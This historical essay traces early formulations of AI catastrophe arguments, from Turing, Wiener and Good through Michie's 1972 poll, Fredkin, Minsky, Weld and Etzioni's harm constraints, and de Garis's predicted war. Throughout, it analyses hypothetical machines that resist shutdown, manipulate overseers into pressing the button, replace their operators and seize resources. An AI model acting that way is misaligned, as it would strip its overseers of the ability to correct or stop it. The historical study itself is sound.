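# Independent formulations of AI risk arguments outside the Singularity Institute and Oxford

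## The argument, the founding organizations and the question of independence

The idea that advanced machines could escape human control, with catastrophic and perhaps permanent results, is older than the electronic computer. Histories of the idea nevertheless focus mostly on two organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) builds its whole account of the 2000s around these two men.

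Several people who held no post at either of these founding organizations made similar arguments. Hugo de Garis, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, predicted a war over whether to build vastly superhuman machines. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published a proposal for keeping such machines safe. Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, tried to derive from first principles how they would behave. Several AI researchers had voiced worries from the 1970s on. If these people reached the argument independently, perhaps the state of computing made it hard to miss and the founders matter less than the histories suggest. The founders matter more if these people borrowed the argument or if nobody acted on what they wrote.

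### Four claims

The argument varies from author to author, but most versions draw on the same four claims:

1. Machines can come to surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. The goals of such machines need not match ours.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to resist interference and to gather resources.
4. People might then lose control for good.

Claim 1 is only about ability. The usual argument for it describes a feedback loop. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better at it than its designers could design an even better one, and so on. The claim does not depend on this loop, because steady work by human engineers could also produce a superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The loop mainly affects how much warning people would get.

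Two considerations support claim 2. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, can be combined with any final goal. On this view, a more intelligent machine is no more likely to be kind. The second is that a designer with good intentions may specify the wrong goal. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Burden explains that the obvious repair also fails, because a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly.

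A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent's choices can be described as seeking the highest expected number. For an action *a*, the expected number is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*). Suppose U is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The sum then reduces to the probability that the count is right. Since 0.9999999 is higher than 0.999999, another recount is always worthwhile, and the function gives no value to the planet that the agent uses up in counting.

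The same calculation leads to claim 3, which later writers call instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody switches it off. Preventing the switch-off then adds 0.8 to the expected number, whether the goal is paperclips or a cure for cancer. More energy, matter and computing power also raise the chance. The machine doesn't have to fear death or want power for this to hold. A designer might try to fix this by giving shutdown a value of its own, but Burden reports a result by Soares and colleagues that counts against this approach. If the value is too low, the machine resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the two sides balance exactly, the machine has a reason to gamble, and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble falls short of the best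 outcomes.

All this assumes a machine that maximizes expected utility, and Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously do so. General intelligence therefore does not require it, and whether advanced machines would work that way is an open question. The objection applies most strongly to claim 3 and the endless recounting. It does not affect claim 1 or the orthogonality thesis.

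Claim 4 does not follow from the other three alone. It also requires a machine with enough influence over the world to act on its reasons, and people who fail to notice or correct the fault in time. Someone can accept the first three claims and still expect progress to be slow enough for repairs. The words "for good" are important because they distinguish this danger from an industrial accident, after which people clear up and change the rules.

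### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing put claims 1 and 4 to a radio audience half a century before the Singularity Institute existed. He presented Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In another passage from the same year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that even then we would feel humbled as a species. Neither passage discusses what the machines would want or whether they would resist being turned off.

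Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplied claim 2. He lectured on it in Chicago in December 1959 and published the text in *Science* as Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. From this he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that even a machine that is only faster than its operators may finish doing damage before they understand what it is doing. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles,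 and that a machine trained on war games could pursue a win on points even if that meant losing the country.

In Wiener's account, machines escape control because people react too slowly, not because the machines resist. This covers part of claim 4 and none of claim 3. He came closest to claim 3 when he compared machines to slaves and wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave already has wishes of his own, so the comparison does not explain why a machine with an arbitrary goal would get in its owner's way. Wiener also accepted claim 1 only in part. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

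The feedback loop behind claim 1 comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that far surpasses any person intellectually and sets off an "intelligence explosion" by designing its own successors. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that later writers often omit this condition and the paper's first sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building such a machine early. Good was therefore arguing for building the machine, while warning about the need to control it.

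Good's other writings follow the same pattern, though the warning gets stronger. He had already made claim 2 in 1959, when he wrote that the explosion could end in utopia or in extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was more optimistic: "properly 'motivated'" machines would give useful political advice, a single one should eventually be under the control of the United Nations, and all this might happen in 1978. He made claim 3 in 1970, in the essay where he also asked for an association to study the matter. He wrote that switching off the power would not be simple, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his famous first sentence should read "extinction", since international competition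 would stop anyone from holding back.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. This criticism is fair to Good's 1965 paper but rather less fair to his 1970 essay. All four claims were on record by 1970, thirty years before the first of the two organizations was founded. Claim 3 still lacked a general argument, because Good told a story about one cunning machine and did not show that machines with quite different goals would have reason to behave the same way.

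### The two organizations

Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute mainly to build safe advanced AI, which he thought might do enormous good, rather than to warn people. He believed that makers could control a superintelligence if they could give it a benevolent character, and he saw the dangers as problems for the builders to solve. The institute later turned from building AI to safety, though Burden cannot say when. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, through research, education and conferences. The paper attributes the danger to indifference and competition for resources, with no malice required. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012.

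The Oxford institute had a broader remit and a richer parent institution. James Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of that sum funded an institute where Bostrom and others could work full-time on what he called big-picture questions, one of which was AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report* describes a multidisciplinary group with an initial term of three years, though it lasted nearly nineteen. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

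Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute and Bostrom at Oxford did not develop the argument separately. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and found that nearly all its core ideas had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's writing (Goertzel 2015, *Superintelligence*). Agreement between Yudkowsky and Bostrom is therefore poor evidence that two people found the same thing independently.

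### Formulation, uptake and recognition

A *formulation* is a written statement of an argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. *Uptake* means that others cite the argument, fund work on it, teach it or act on it, which may not happen even after it is written down. *Recognition* means that a large part of a profession or of the public treats the risk as a serious question.

Wiener's lecture shows how far apart these can lie. The formulation was clear, its author was famous, and it appeared in one of the most widely read scientific journals. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces the newspaper headlines that followed, and the reply from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who said that a machine is no genie, has no will, and gives out nothing that people have not put in. Headlines and a rebuttal amount to some uptake, though of a thin kind. (The rebuttal also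 missed. Wiener's bottle factory needs no will to ruin its owner, only an order that it carries out to the letter.)

Wiener's argument did not gain recognition. Five years later Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the problem of controlling such a machine outside science fiction. Much later, a contributor to Less Wrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, wrote in the post *Norbert Wiener’s paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”* of being struck by how strongly Wiener's themes overlapped with the forum's own. One reader's surprise is weak evidence that the forum came to these themes without much help from Wiener.

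### Two explanations

Turing described the problem on the radio in 1951, but institutes and funding came only long afterwards. One explanation for the delay is that conditions had to change first. Computers became faster, programs began to learn, and AI researchers began to model their systems as agents that maximize expected value. On this view, anyone who knew the field could then find the argument, and the problem would have received attention with or without Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

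The other answer credits policy entrepreneurs, people who use their time, money and reputation to get a problem onto an agenda. On this view, the argument existed for decades without effect, and it took somebody to found an institute, find donors and write the book that people read.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If conditions were responsible, many unconnected authors should have made the argument soon after the relevant advances, and interest should have grown even where neither organization was active. If entrepreneurs were responsible, isolated formulations should have had no influence, and uptake should have tracked the organizations' money and publications. Dates alone will not always distinguish the two. For example, deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) took off from 2012, *Superintelligence* came out two years later, and Burden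 credits both with drawing in talent and funding. Both explanations could also be right, if conditions explain who thought of the argument and entrepreneurs explain who listened to it.

In his timeline, Muehlhauser describes the ideas as changing gradually as they passed from mind to mind over many decades, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men." This counts against giving the founders sole credit, but it counts equally against independent discovery, because it implies that people were learning the ideas from each other.

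### A scale of independence

How much an outsider's agreement is worth therefore depends on where the outsider got the argument. Four steps, from most to least independent of the founding organizations, are enough to sort the cases:

1. The author wrote before the organizations existed.
2. The author wrote later, without contact with them.
3. The author had contact with them but reached the conclusion by a different route.
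4. The author derived the argument from their work.

Contact includes reading, meeting and writing letters. The scale applies to a piece of writing rather than to a person, since someone may publish one paper before meeting Yudkowsky and another after. The second step is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something did not happen. The third depends on the reasoning, so an author who knew the institute's people but started from different premises has still added something of his own.

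Turing, Wiener and Good all belong on the first step, but their ideas do not count as three separate discoveries. Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, and Good's 1962 chapter opens with Turing's work. Wiener mentioned Samuel Butler, who had predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule mankind. Vinge drew heavily on Good, and later writers drew on both, so similarities between Good's work in 1965 and Bostrom's in 2014 may be due to this influence.

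The founding date is also only a rough guide to independence. From 1991 the extropians mailing list carried hundreds of exchanges on these subjects, and Muehlhauser traces ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public to that list. Someone writing in 1998 could have picked up the argument there two years before the Singularity Institute opened. Judging whether work from the 1990s was independent therefore depends as much on whom the author corresponded with as on when it was written.

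## Warnings by AI researchers from 1972 to 1995

The AI warnings published between 1972 and 1995 predate both the Singularity Institute and the Oxford group. They were not necessarily independent of one another, because the researchers often knew each other and some had read I. J. Good. Several held senior posts at leading laboratories, so obscurity cannot explain why their warnings had so little effect.

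### Michie's meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie had worked as a code breaker at Bletchley Park, where Good was his best friend. By 1972 he directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. That June, he and nine other men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como discussing the social implications of machine intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the meeting. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs it from archives.

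Nearly all the participants came from AI research or the computer industry. The exception was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie also chose the reading, which included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine but not Wiener's lecture, so the group had Good's paper at hand when it considered whether machines might take over.

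Cordell Green of Stanford wrote up the risks they discussed. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Autonomous networks that ran cities might disregard human values. Political megalomaniacs might use machine intelligence, countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it, and democracies might turn tyrannical through better surveillance and persuasion.

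In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973), Michie described how people might lose control of computer systems. Cities would connect the computer networks that ran their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks. Engineers would then add planning and decision-making abilities borrowed from robots built for space and the oceans. City dwellers could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. As remedies, Michie suggested audits of computer programs, research on programs that can analyse other programs, and programs that teach people to use intelligent systems.

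This argument supports part of claim 4 and hardly uses the other three claims. People cannot switch the network off because they need the electricity and the sewers, so it doesn't have to be smarter than people or resist them. Only the item about disregarding human values resembles claim 2, and Green's outline gives no reason why a network would disregard them.

John McCarthy, who had organized the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, came closer to the full argument while rejecting most of it. In April 1972 he told Michie what he would argue at the villa. He thought programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, perhaps in five years and perhaps in five hundred. Once a machine equalled a man, he expected the next generation of computers to put it far ahead. McCarthy therefore accepted claim 1, but on the basis of faster hardware rather than Good's feedback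 loop.

He did not accept claim 3. He thought a machine would want freedom or power only if somebody deliberately programmed human motives into it, and that it was easier and better to program machines to tell us how to reach our goals subject to constraints. But he then described a case that counts against this view. Suppose engineers build a system that improves itself in ways they don't understand, and they program it to get its designer to press a reward button. Controlling the designer may be easier for the machine than pleasing him. The machine would then have a reason to control him even though nobody programmed it to want power, which is claim 3 for one particular goal.

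McCarthy said that such work might be dangerous without precautions but that existing efforts were too primitive to worry about. Policy could wait. By the time people understood AI well enough to build it, they would know more about the options, and they could ask the machine itself what each policy would lead to. He doubted that the meeting was worth holding, though he did attend. (A well-known history of AI by Margaret Boden has him refusing to go, which Powell corrects.)

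The group signed a conclusion that took much the same view. They acknowledged that computing was having increasingly important social consequences, said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and proposed no action. Powell calls the claim that it was "too early" disingenuous and attributes it partly to fear of losing research money. The timing fits that explanation in Michie's case, since the mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing AI for the British government. Lighthill criticized Michie's work in his report and recommended moving funds elsewhere. In his plans of April 1971, Michie had listed only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers, but the write-up of the meeting gave roughly equal space to benefits. Powell's charge is less convincing against McCarthy, who had told Michie privately two months before the meeting that policy could wait.

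### The poll of 1972

Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence then received the same questions, and Michie reported their answers in *Nature*. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it chose "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

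Michie gave no exact figures for this question and did not say how many people skipped it. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he reported little about the method, and says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell's archival work makes it likely that he did, since the questions were his. The respondents also had no definition of "takeover", so someone who ticked "substantial" may have been thinking of Good's machine or of a city whose people no longer understood its computers.

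More detail survives about the respondents' answers on timing. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, about 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. At least some of those who saw a substantial risk may therefore have expected it to arise only after their own careers. Most respondents also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

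Despite these faults, the poll is evidence against the view that AI researchers had never considered the danger. Around half of those who answered the question were unwilling to call the risk negligible, 28 years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. But choosing an answer in a poll does not amount to recognizing the risk, and the respondents did not go on to study it. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and he knows of no other expert survey on its timing until 2005.

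Michie kept trying. According to Powell, he asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study, although Balfour had told him that the others showed little enthusiasm. He tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but never found enough money and participants. He invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. The only preliminary reading for its part on the social aspects of AI was *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a survey of AI experts on when hypothetical products would appear and whether their uses were desirable.

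Michie was a policy entrepreneur by any reasonable definition. He had standing in the field, contacts in two countries and a willingness to spend years on the problem, but he could not get his colleagues to take it up, which shows that an energetic advocate was not enough in the 1970s. He was also not hostile to AI. When Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a book in 1976 condemning AI researchers for not questioning their effect on humanity, Michie accused him of "demagogy".

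### Fredkin on pulling the plug

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the fullest warning of the 1970s. Pamela McCorduck recorded his remarks in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI.

Fredkin began with the speed at which intelligent machines could communicate. In his example, two such machines, Sam and George, stand close together so that they can exchange information quickly. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the person finishes the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said in their lives. Fredkin concluded that people and such machines would have little to say to each other unless the machines condescended to talk.

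He expected machines to develop independent goals whatever people did, though he allowed that there might be some way to postpone or even avoid this. He reasoned that it is very hard to keep something a million times smarter than you as a slave. This argument has the same weakness as Wiener's comparison with slaves, because both assume that the machine has wishes.

Fredkin's remark about the plug is better. He said that a machine that smart could make sure nobody ever pulled the plug, "regardless of its real motives". It might keep people happy by providing various cures. This is more general than Good's story of a machine that recommends its own operators, because Fredkin applied it to a machine with any motives. But he said only that the machine could protect itself, while claim 3 holds that it would have a reason to.

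Fredkin based his policy views on the falling price of hardware. For five dollars he could buy a better machine than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier. If this went on, a paper boy could afford the hardware for AI with a month's earnings, and a lone genius could develop it in private. Licensing computers had never been practical, and he thought that only a sudden worldwide ban on electricity, with the death penalty for using it, might work. He therefore thought it was impossible to hold back the research, as Weizenbaum wished, and that the best course was to develop AI in a way that served society as a whole. Society would also need AI to detect anyone building it in secret.

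Fredkin also replied to McCarthy that asking an intelligent machine what to do about intelligent machines presumes that "the good guys" have one first. He expected a machine, once it became smart, to achieve in hours what had taken people tens of thousands of years. If that happened at Stanford, the danger was that the Stanford AI laboratory, rather than the United States, might take over the world.

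All four claims appear in these remarks in some form, and anyone in the field could observe one important premise, the falling price of computing. This gives some support to the view that conditions led people to the argument. But Fredkin was replying to McCarthy and Weizenbaum by name, so he was not reasoning alone.

He also told McCorduck that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did, and that his colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some agreed with him but thought it would be a great disservice to say so. Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming, which he thought would be too late. This is one man's account, but it is consistent with the advice to wait that came out of Serbelloni, and with a poll in which many researchers conceded the risk and did nothing about it. Researchers may have avoided talking about machines taking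 over the world partly because the field's reputation was already weak. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on "the border of respectability".

### Minsky's genie and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, told McCorduck that "a certain number of people" should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. He gave reasons for worry in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's short novel *True Names*.

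In his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted the end of programming as people then knew it. Users would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and large programs would work out their intentions and write the code. He warned that this would be dangerous as well as convenient. The more freedom we give a servant to choose how to reach our goals, he argued, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may learn too late that the servant misinterpreted those goals.

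Up to this point, Minsky's argument restates Wiener's bottle factory example. Minsky then added a difficulty that Wiener had not dealt with. Wiener's advice assumes that builders start with a definite purpose. Minsky thought our goals themselves are ambiguous, although we tell ourselves that we know what we want and merely can't express it clearly, so better communication with the machine would not solve the problem.

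Minsky asked whether someone offered three wishes by a genie wouldn't first wish to be told what they want most. That wish would let the genie choose the goals as well as the means. Minsky thought that builders would be tempted to hand over the same choices to programs that make themselves more and more powerful, partly to gain power and partly to avoid working out their own desires. With such programs, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

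Minsky very probably wrote this passage in 1984, although he later revised the afterword considerably for the web. An alternative text with the same date, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), has the genie and the sentence about careless design in almost the same words.

In the afterword, Minsky made claim 2 more fully than any earlier warning had and took claim 1 for granted. He gave examples from fiction of machines overriding people, such as the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, who protect people from themselves, and Arthur C. Clarke's HAL, who decides that the crew cannot properly appreciate the mission. He did not explain how a careless design would lead a machine to do this. He then asked whether a machine could duplicate a person's character. The warning takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay on how minds use symbols.

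Another example credited to Minsky supplies the missing mechanism. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports his speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. This example isolates claim 3 because a proof isn't made of matter, so the AI would consume the planet only as a means to its goal. With a paperclip maximizer, a reader may blame the goal itself, since paperclips are made of matter.

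Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Minsky's example from the 2010 edition of a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, not from anything Minsky wrote. Minsky may well have given the example decades earlier, but a report printed in 2010 cannot establish that he did so before Omohundro published a general argument for the same conclusion in 2008.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years and would then educate itself until its powers were "incalculable". The quotation is unreliable. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser lists several clear errors elsewhere in the article, including the name "Ronald Turing".

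### Weld and Etzioni's constraints against harm

In 1989 Hugo de Garis published an article on the political side of the argument. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, took up a technical side in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and asked how to build such a rule into the planning programs of their day.

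In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that a machine could cause harm while doing what it was told. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. In another, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

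A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. One way to make it avoid harm is to give it a utility function that assigns low values to harmful outcomes. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because of the computation involved, since finding the best plan may require examining every plan. Their planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal without violating its constraints, and they defined two kinds of constraints.

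The stricter one is called *dont-disturb*. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after action number j in a plan of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and for every object that C could refer to,

> if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

A dont-disturb constraint on a condition C forbids the agent to make C false, even briefly, but does not require it to make C true where C was already false. If the constraint is that a colleague's files stay private, and one of them is already public, the agent can leave that file alone. Dont-disturb constraints therefore cannot contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. A set of ordinary rules about how the world must be can be impossible to satisfy, and no general procedure can detect every such case.

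For the disk, the constraint is that every file is either on tape or still on the disk. Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before it adds the action to the plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out the conditions under which they would conflict. Here they conflict if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

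- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing and may go ahead. This fails here, because paper.tex did exist.
- **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that those conditions do not hold. This fails too, because the deletion removes the file unconditionally.
- **Evade.** The planner can add a step that keeps the constraint true. It copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
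- **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free the space.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides a direct order, just as Asimov's First Law overrides his Second. The agent therefore disobeys the user if it cannot carry out an order without violating such a constraint.

The milder constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself. With G as the goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if

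> whenever C is true in W₀, either C is true in Wₙ, or G itself requires C to be false.

Under restore, C may be false along the way as long as it is true at the end. An agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. If the only way to carry out an order leaves one file uncompressed, the agent still does so. The order of priority is therefore dont-disturb, the user's goal, then restore.

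The planner handles restore in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up, abandoning any that it cannot achieve. If two actions would both reach the goal, the planner may choose the one that leaves a permanent mess. It won't go back and choose the other, because that might mean searching through every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated because, they explained, most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

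Checking one action against one constraint is fast, and the time it takes grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the number of terms in the constraint. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may then have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop. Weld and Etzioni also considered asking an agent to use as little of a resource as possible, the opposite of what Minsky's theorem prover would do. They had no efficient method for this, because finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan.

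This is a limited method for claim 2 because it moves the problem from the goal to the list of constraints. The planner avoids only the harms covered by conditions that somebody has written down, so a user who forgets to mention photographs may lose them. Minsky's point applies here too, since people who cannot say exactly what they want will also have trouble listing everything they want left alone.

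Claim 3 cannot apply in this setting. Weld and Etzioni used the standard assumptions of planning research at the time, under which the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state and nothing changes except through its own actions. Nobody else can switch the agent off, so it has nothing to resist. Accepting any adequate plan also avoids the endless recounting of paperclips, but it doesn't rule out seizing resources. If the first plan the planner finds involves taking over the neighbours' computers, and no constraint covers them, it will accept that plan.

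Weld and Etzioni called their paper "a call to arms" and did not claim to have found the right formalization. They listed open questions and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. They did not address claims 1 and 4. The agent in their examples is an assistant with little intelligence and too much access, and the damage it causes is serious but not permanent for humanity.

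Weld and Etzioni's paper is nevertheless the best evidence that AI researchers before 2000 did more than make passing remarks about safety. It contains exact definitions, an algorithm, an analysis of how much computation the algorithm needs, and a list of problems for others to solve. They published it at the main American AI conference. Minsky's afterword and Fredkin's comments to a historian can fairly be called passing remarks. That description fits Michie less well, because he wanted a programme but could not get one.

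Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to arms set out to start a field, but it drew only one direct response and a reprint in fifteen years. The response was Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), and the reprint appeared in the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Weld and Etzioni 2009). The narrower objection therefore still holds that early research on safe agents, which existed by 1994, dealt with careless obedience rather than machines that escape control, and that no institution kept it going.

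### Russell and Norvig's textbook

Students were more likely to meet the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Russell and Norvig. The first edition, published in 1995, closed by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell and Norvig pointed to possible good and bad outcomes without firmly favoring either view, so they did not formulate an argument for AI risk. Still, it was unusual for a textbook to end by asking whether its subject was a good idea, and neither the Singularity Institute nor Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute existed yet to suggest the question.

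The third edition, published at the end of 2009 but dated 2010, keeps the question at the end, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares note. It also has a section on the ethics and risks of AI, which treats human extinction as a possible result of success. The section mentions Minsky's theorem prover, Omohundro's 2008 paper, and a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI.

The question in the 1995 edition therefore belongs on the first step of the scale of independence. The discussion in the 2010 edition draws on work from the Singularity Institute, which Russell and Norvig were by then passing on to their students. AI researchers were also paying more attention by then, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09.

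Russell later became a prominent advocate of research on the problem. An early sign was his reply to a survey of AI experts, which PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* reproduces. He wrote that the general nature of intelligence would make AI harder to manage and control than engineered biological systems, and that the field needed to take itself seriously: "It is time to grow up." Bostrom and one other person ran the survey. Michie had put similar questions to the profession in 1972 on his own initiative.

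## De Garis's argument for a war over superintelligent machines

Hugo de Garis thought superintelligent machines could cause a catastrophe before anyone had built one. He predicted a war between people who want to build such machines and people who want to stop them, and came to expect it to kill billions. The possibility that the machines would exterminate humanity matters in his argument mainly because fear of it starts the war.

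De Garis, an Australian born in 1947, worked with computers in industry before returning to university at 40 to take a doctorate in AI in Brussels. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) asked who or what would be the planet's dominant species in the twenty-first century. *AI Magazine* ran the article as a cover story in June 1989. A companion piece, which he wrote that May for a philosophy journal, appeared as de Garis (1990), *The 21st. Century Artilect*. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine of vastly superhuman intelligence.

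De Garis wrote both articles about eleven years before the Singularity Institute opened, so they belong on the first step of the scale of independence. But he knew of earlier warnings. The subtitle of the philosophy article contains Good's phrase "ultra intelligent machine", and its references include a book by Michie as well as McCorduck's history of AI, in which Fredkin explained why nobody would manage to pull the plug on such a machine.

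### Machines that experiment on themselves

De Garis's argument started from hardware. He expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the brain within one human generation, and researchers to learn to use them in brainlike ways within two. His confidence came partly from the revival of neural networks, systems of many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. He thought engineers would build brainlike computers, brain scientists would experiment on them, and engineers would use each discovery in the next design.

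De Garis accepted that engineers would build some machines that showed real intelligence and still obeyed. He worried about the "Darwinian artilect", a machine that makes random changes to itself and keeps the ones that succeed. Its signals would travel about a million times faster than a brain's, its size would have no obvious limit, and each improvement would speed up the next. This is Good's feedback loop with a large element of trial and selection.

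Such a machine could judge a change to one of its lower parts by whether the change serves the parts above, but it would have no higher part by which to judge changes to its top-level structures. Living things face the same problem, and for them the test is survival. De Garis thought the machines might have no other test. But survival works as a test only if some variants die, and a new machine might not let its makers terminate it. If the failed experiments live on, they use up scarce resources. The machines would then have to limit their experiments and stagnate, accept reproduction and death, or move out into space.

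This comes close to claim 3, on resisting interference and gathering resources, but the reasoning is different. The usual argument starts from a machine with a settled goal, whereas de Garis's machines would come to protect themselves because selection removes the ones that don't. The weak point is his assumption that survival is the only possible test of a redesign. A machine could also judge a redesign by how well it would serve its existing goals, and would then have little reason to change them.

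The rest of de Garis's argument depends only on unpredictability. People could not foresee what a change to an artilect's brain would do, because that would take a greater intellect than their own. The machine's "moral circuits" might change until it no longer felt any sympathy for us. If materials ran short, it might then decide to remove the hungriest of the inferior species, much as people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms. This is claim 2, that a machine's goals need not match ours, but with a new cause. De Garis's machine may drift away from suitable instructions, whereas Wiener's does exactly what it is told.

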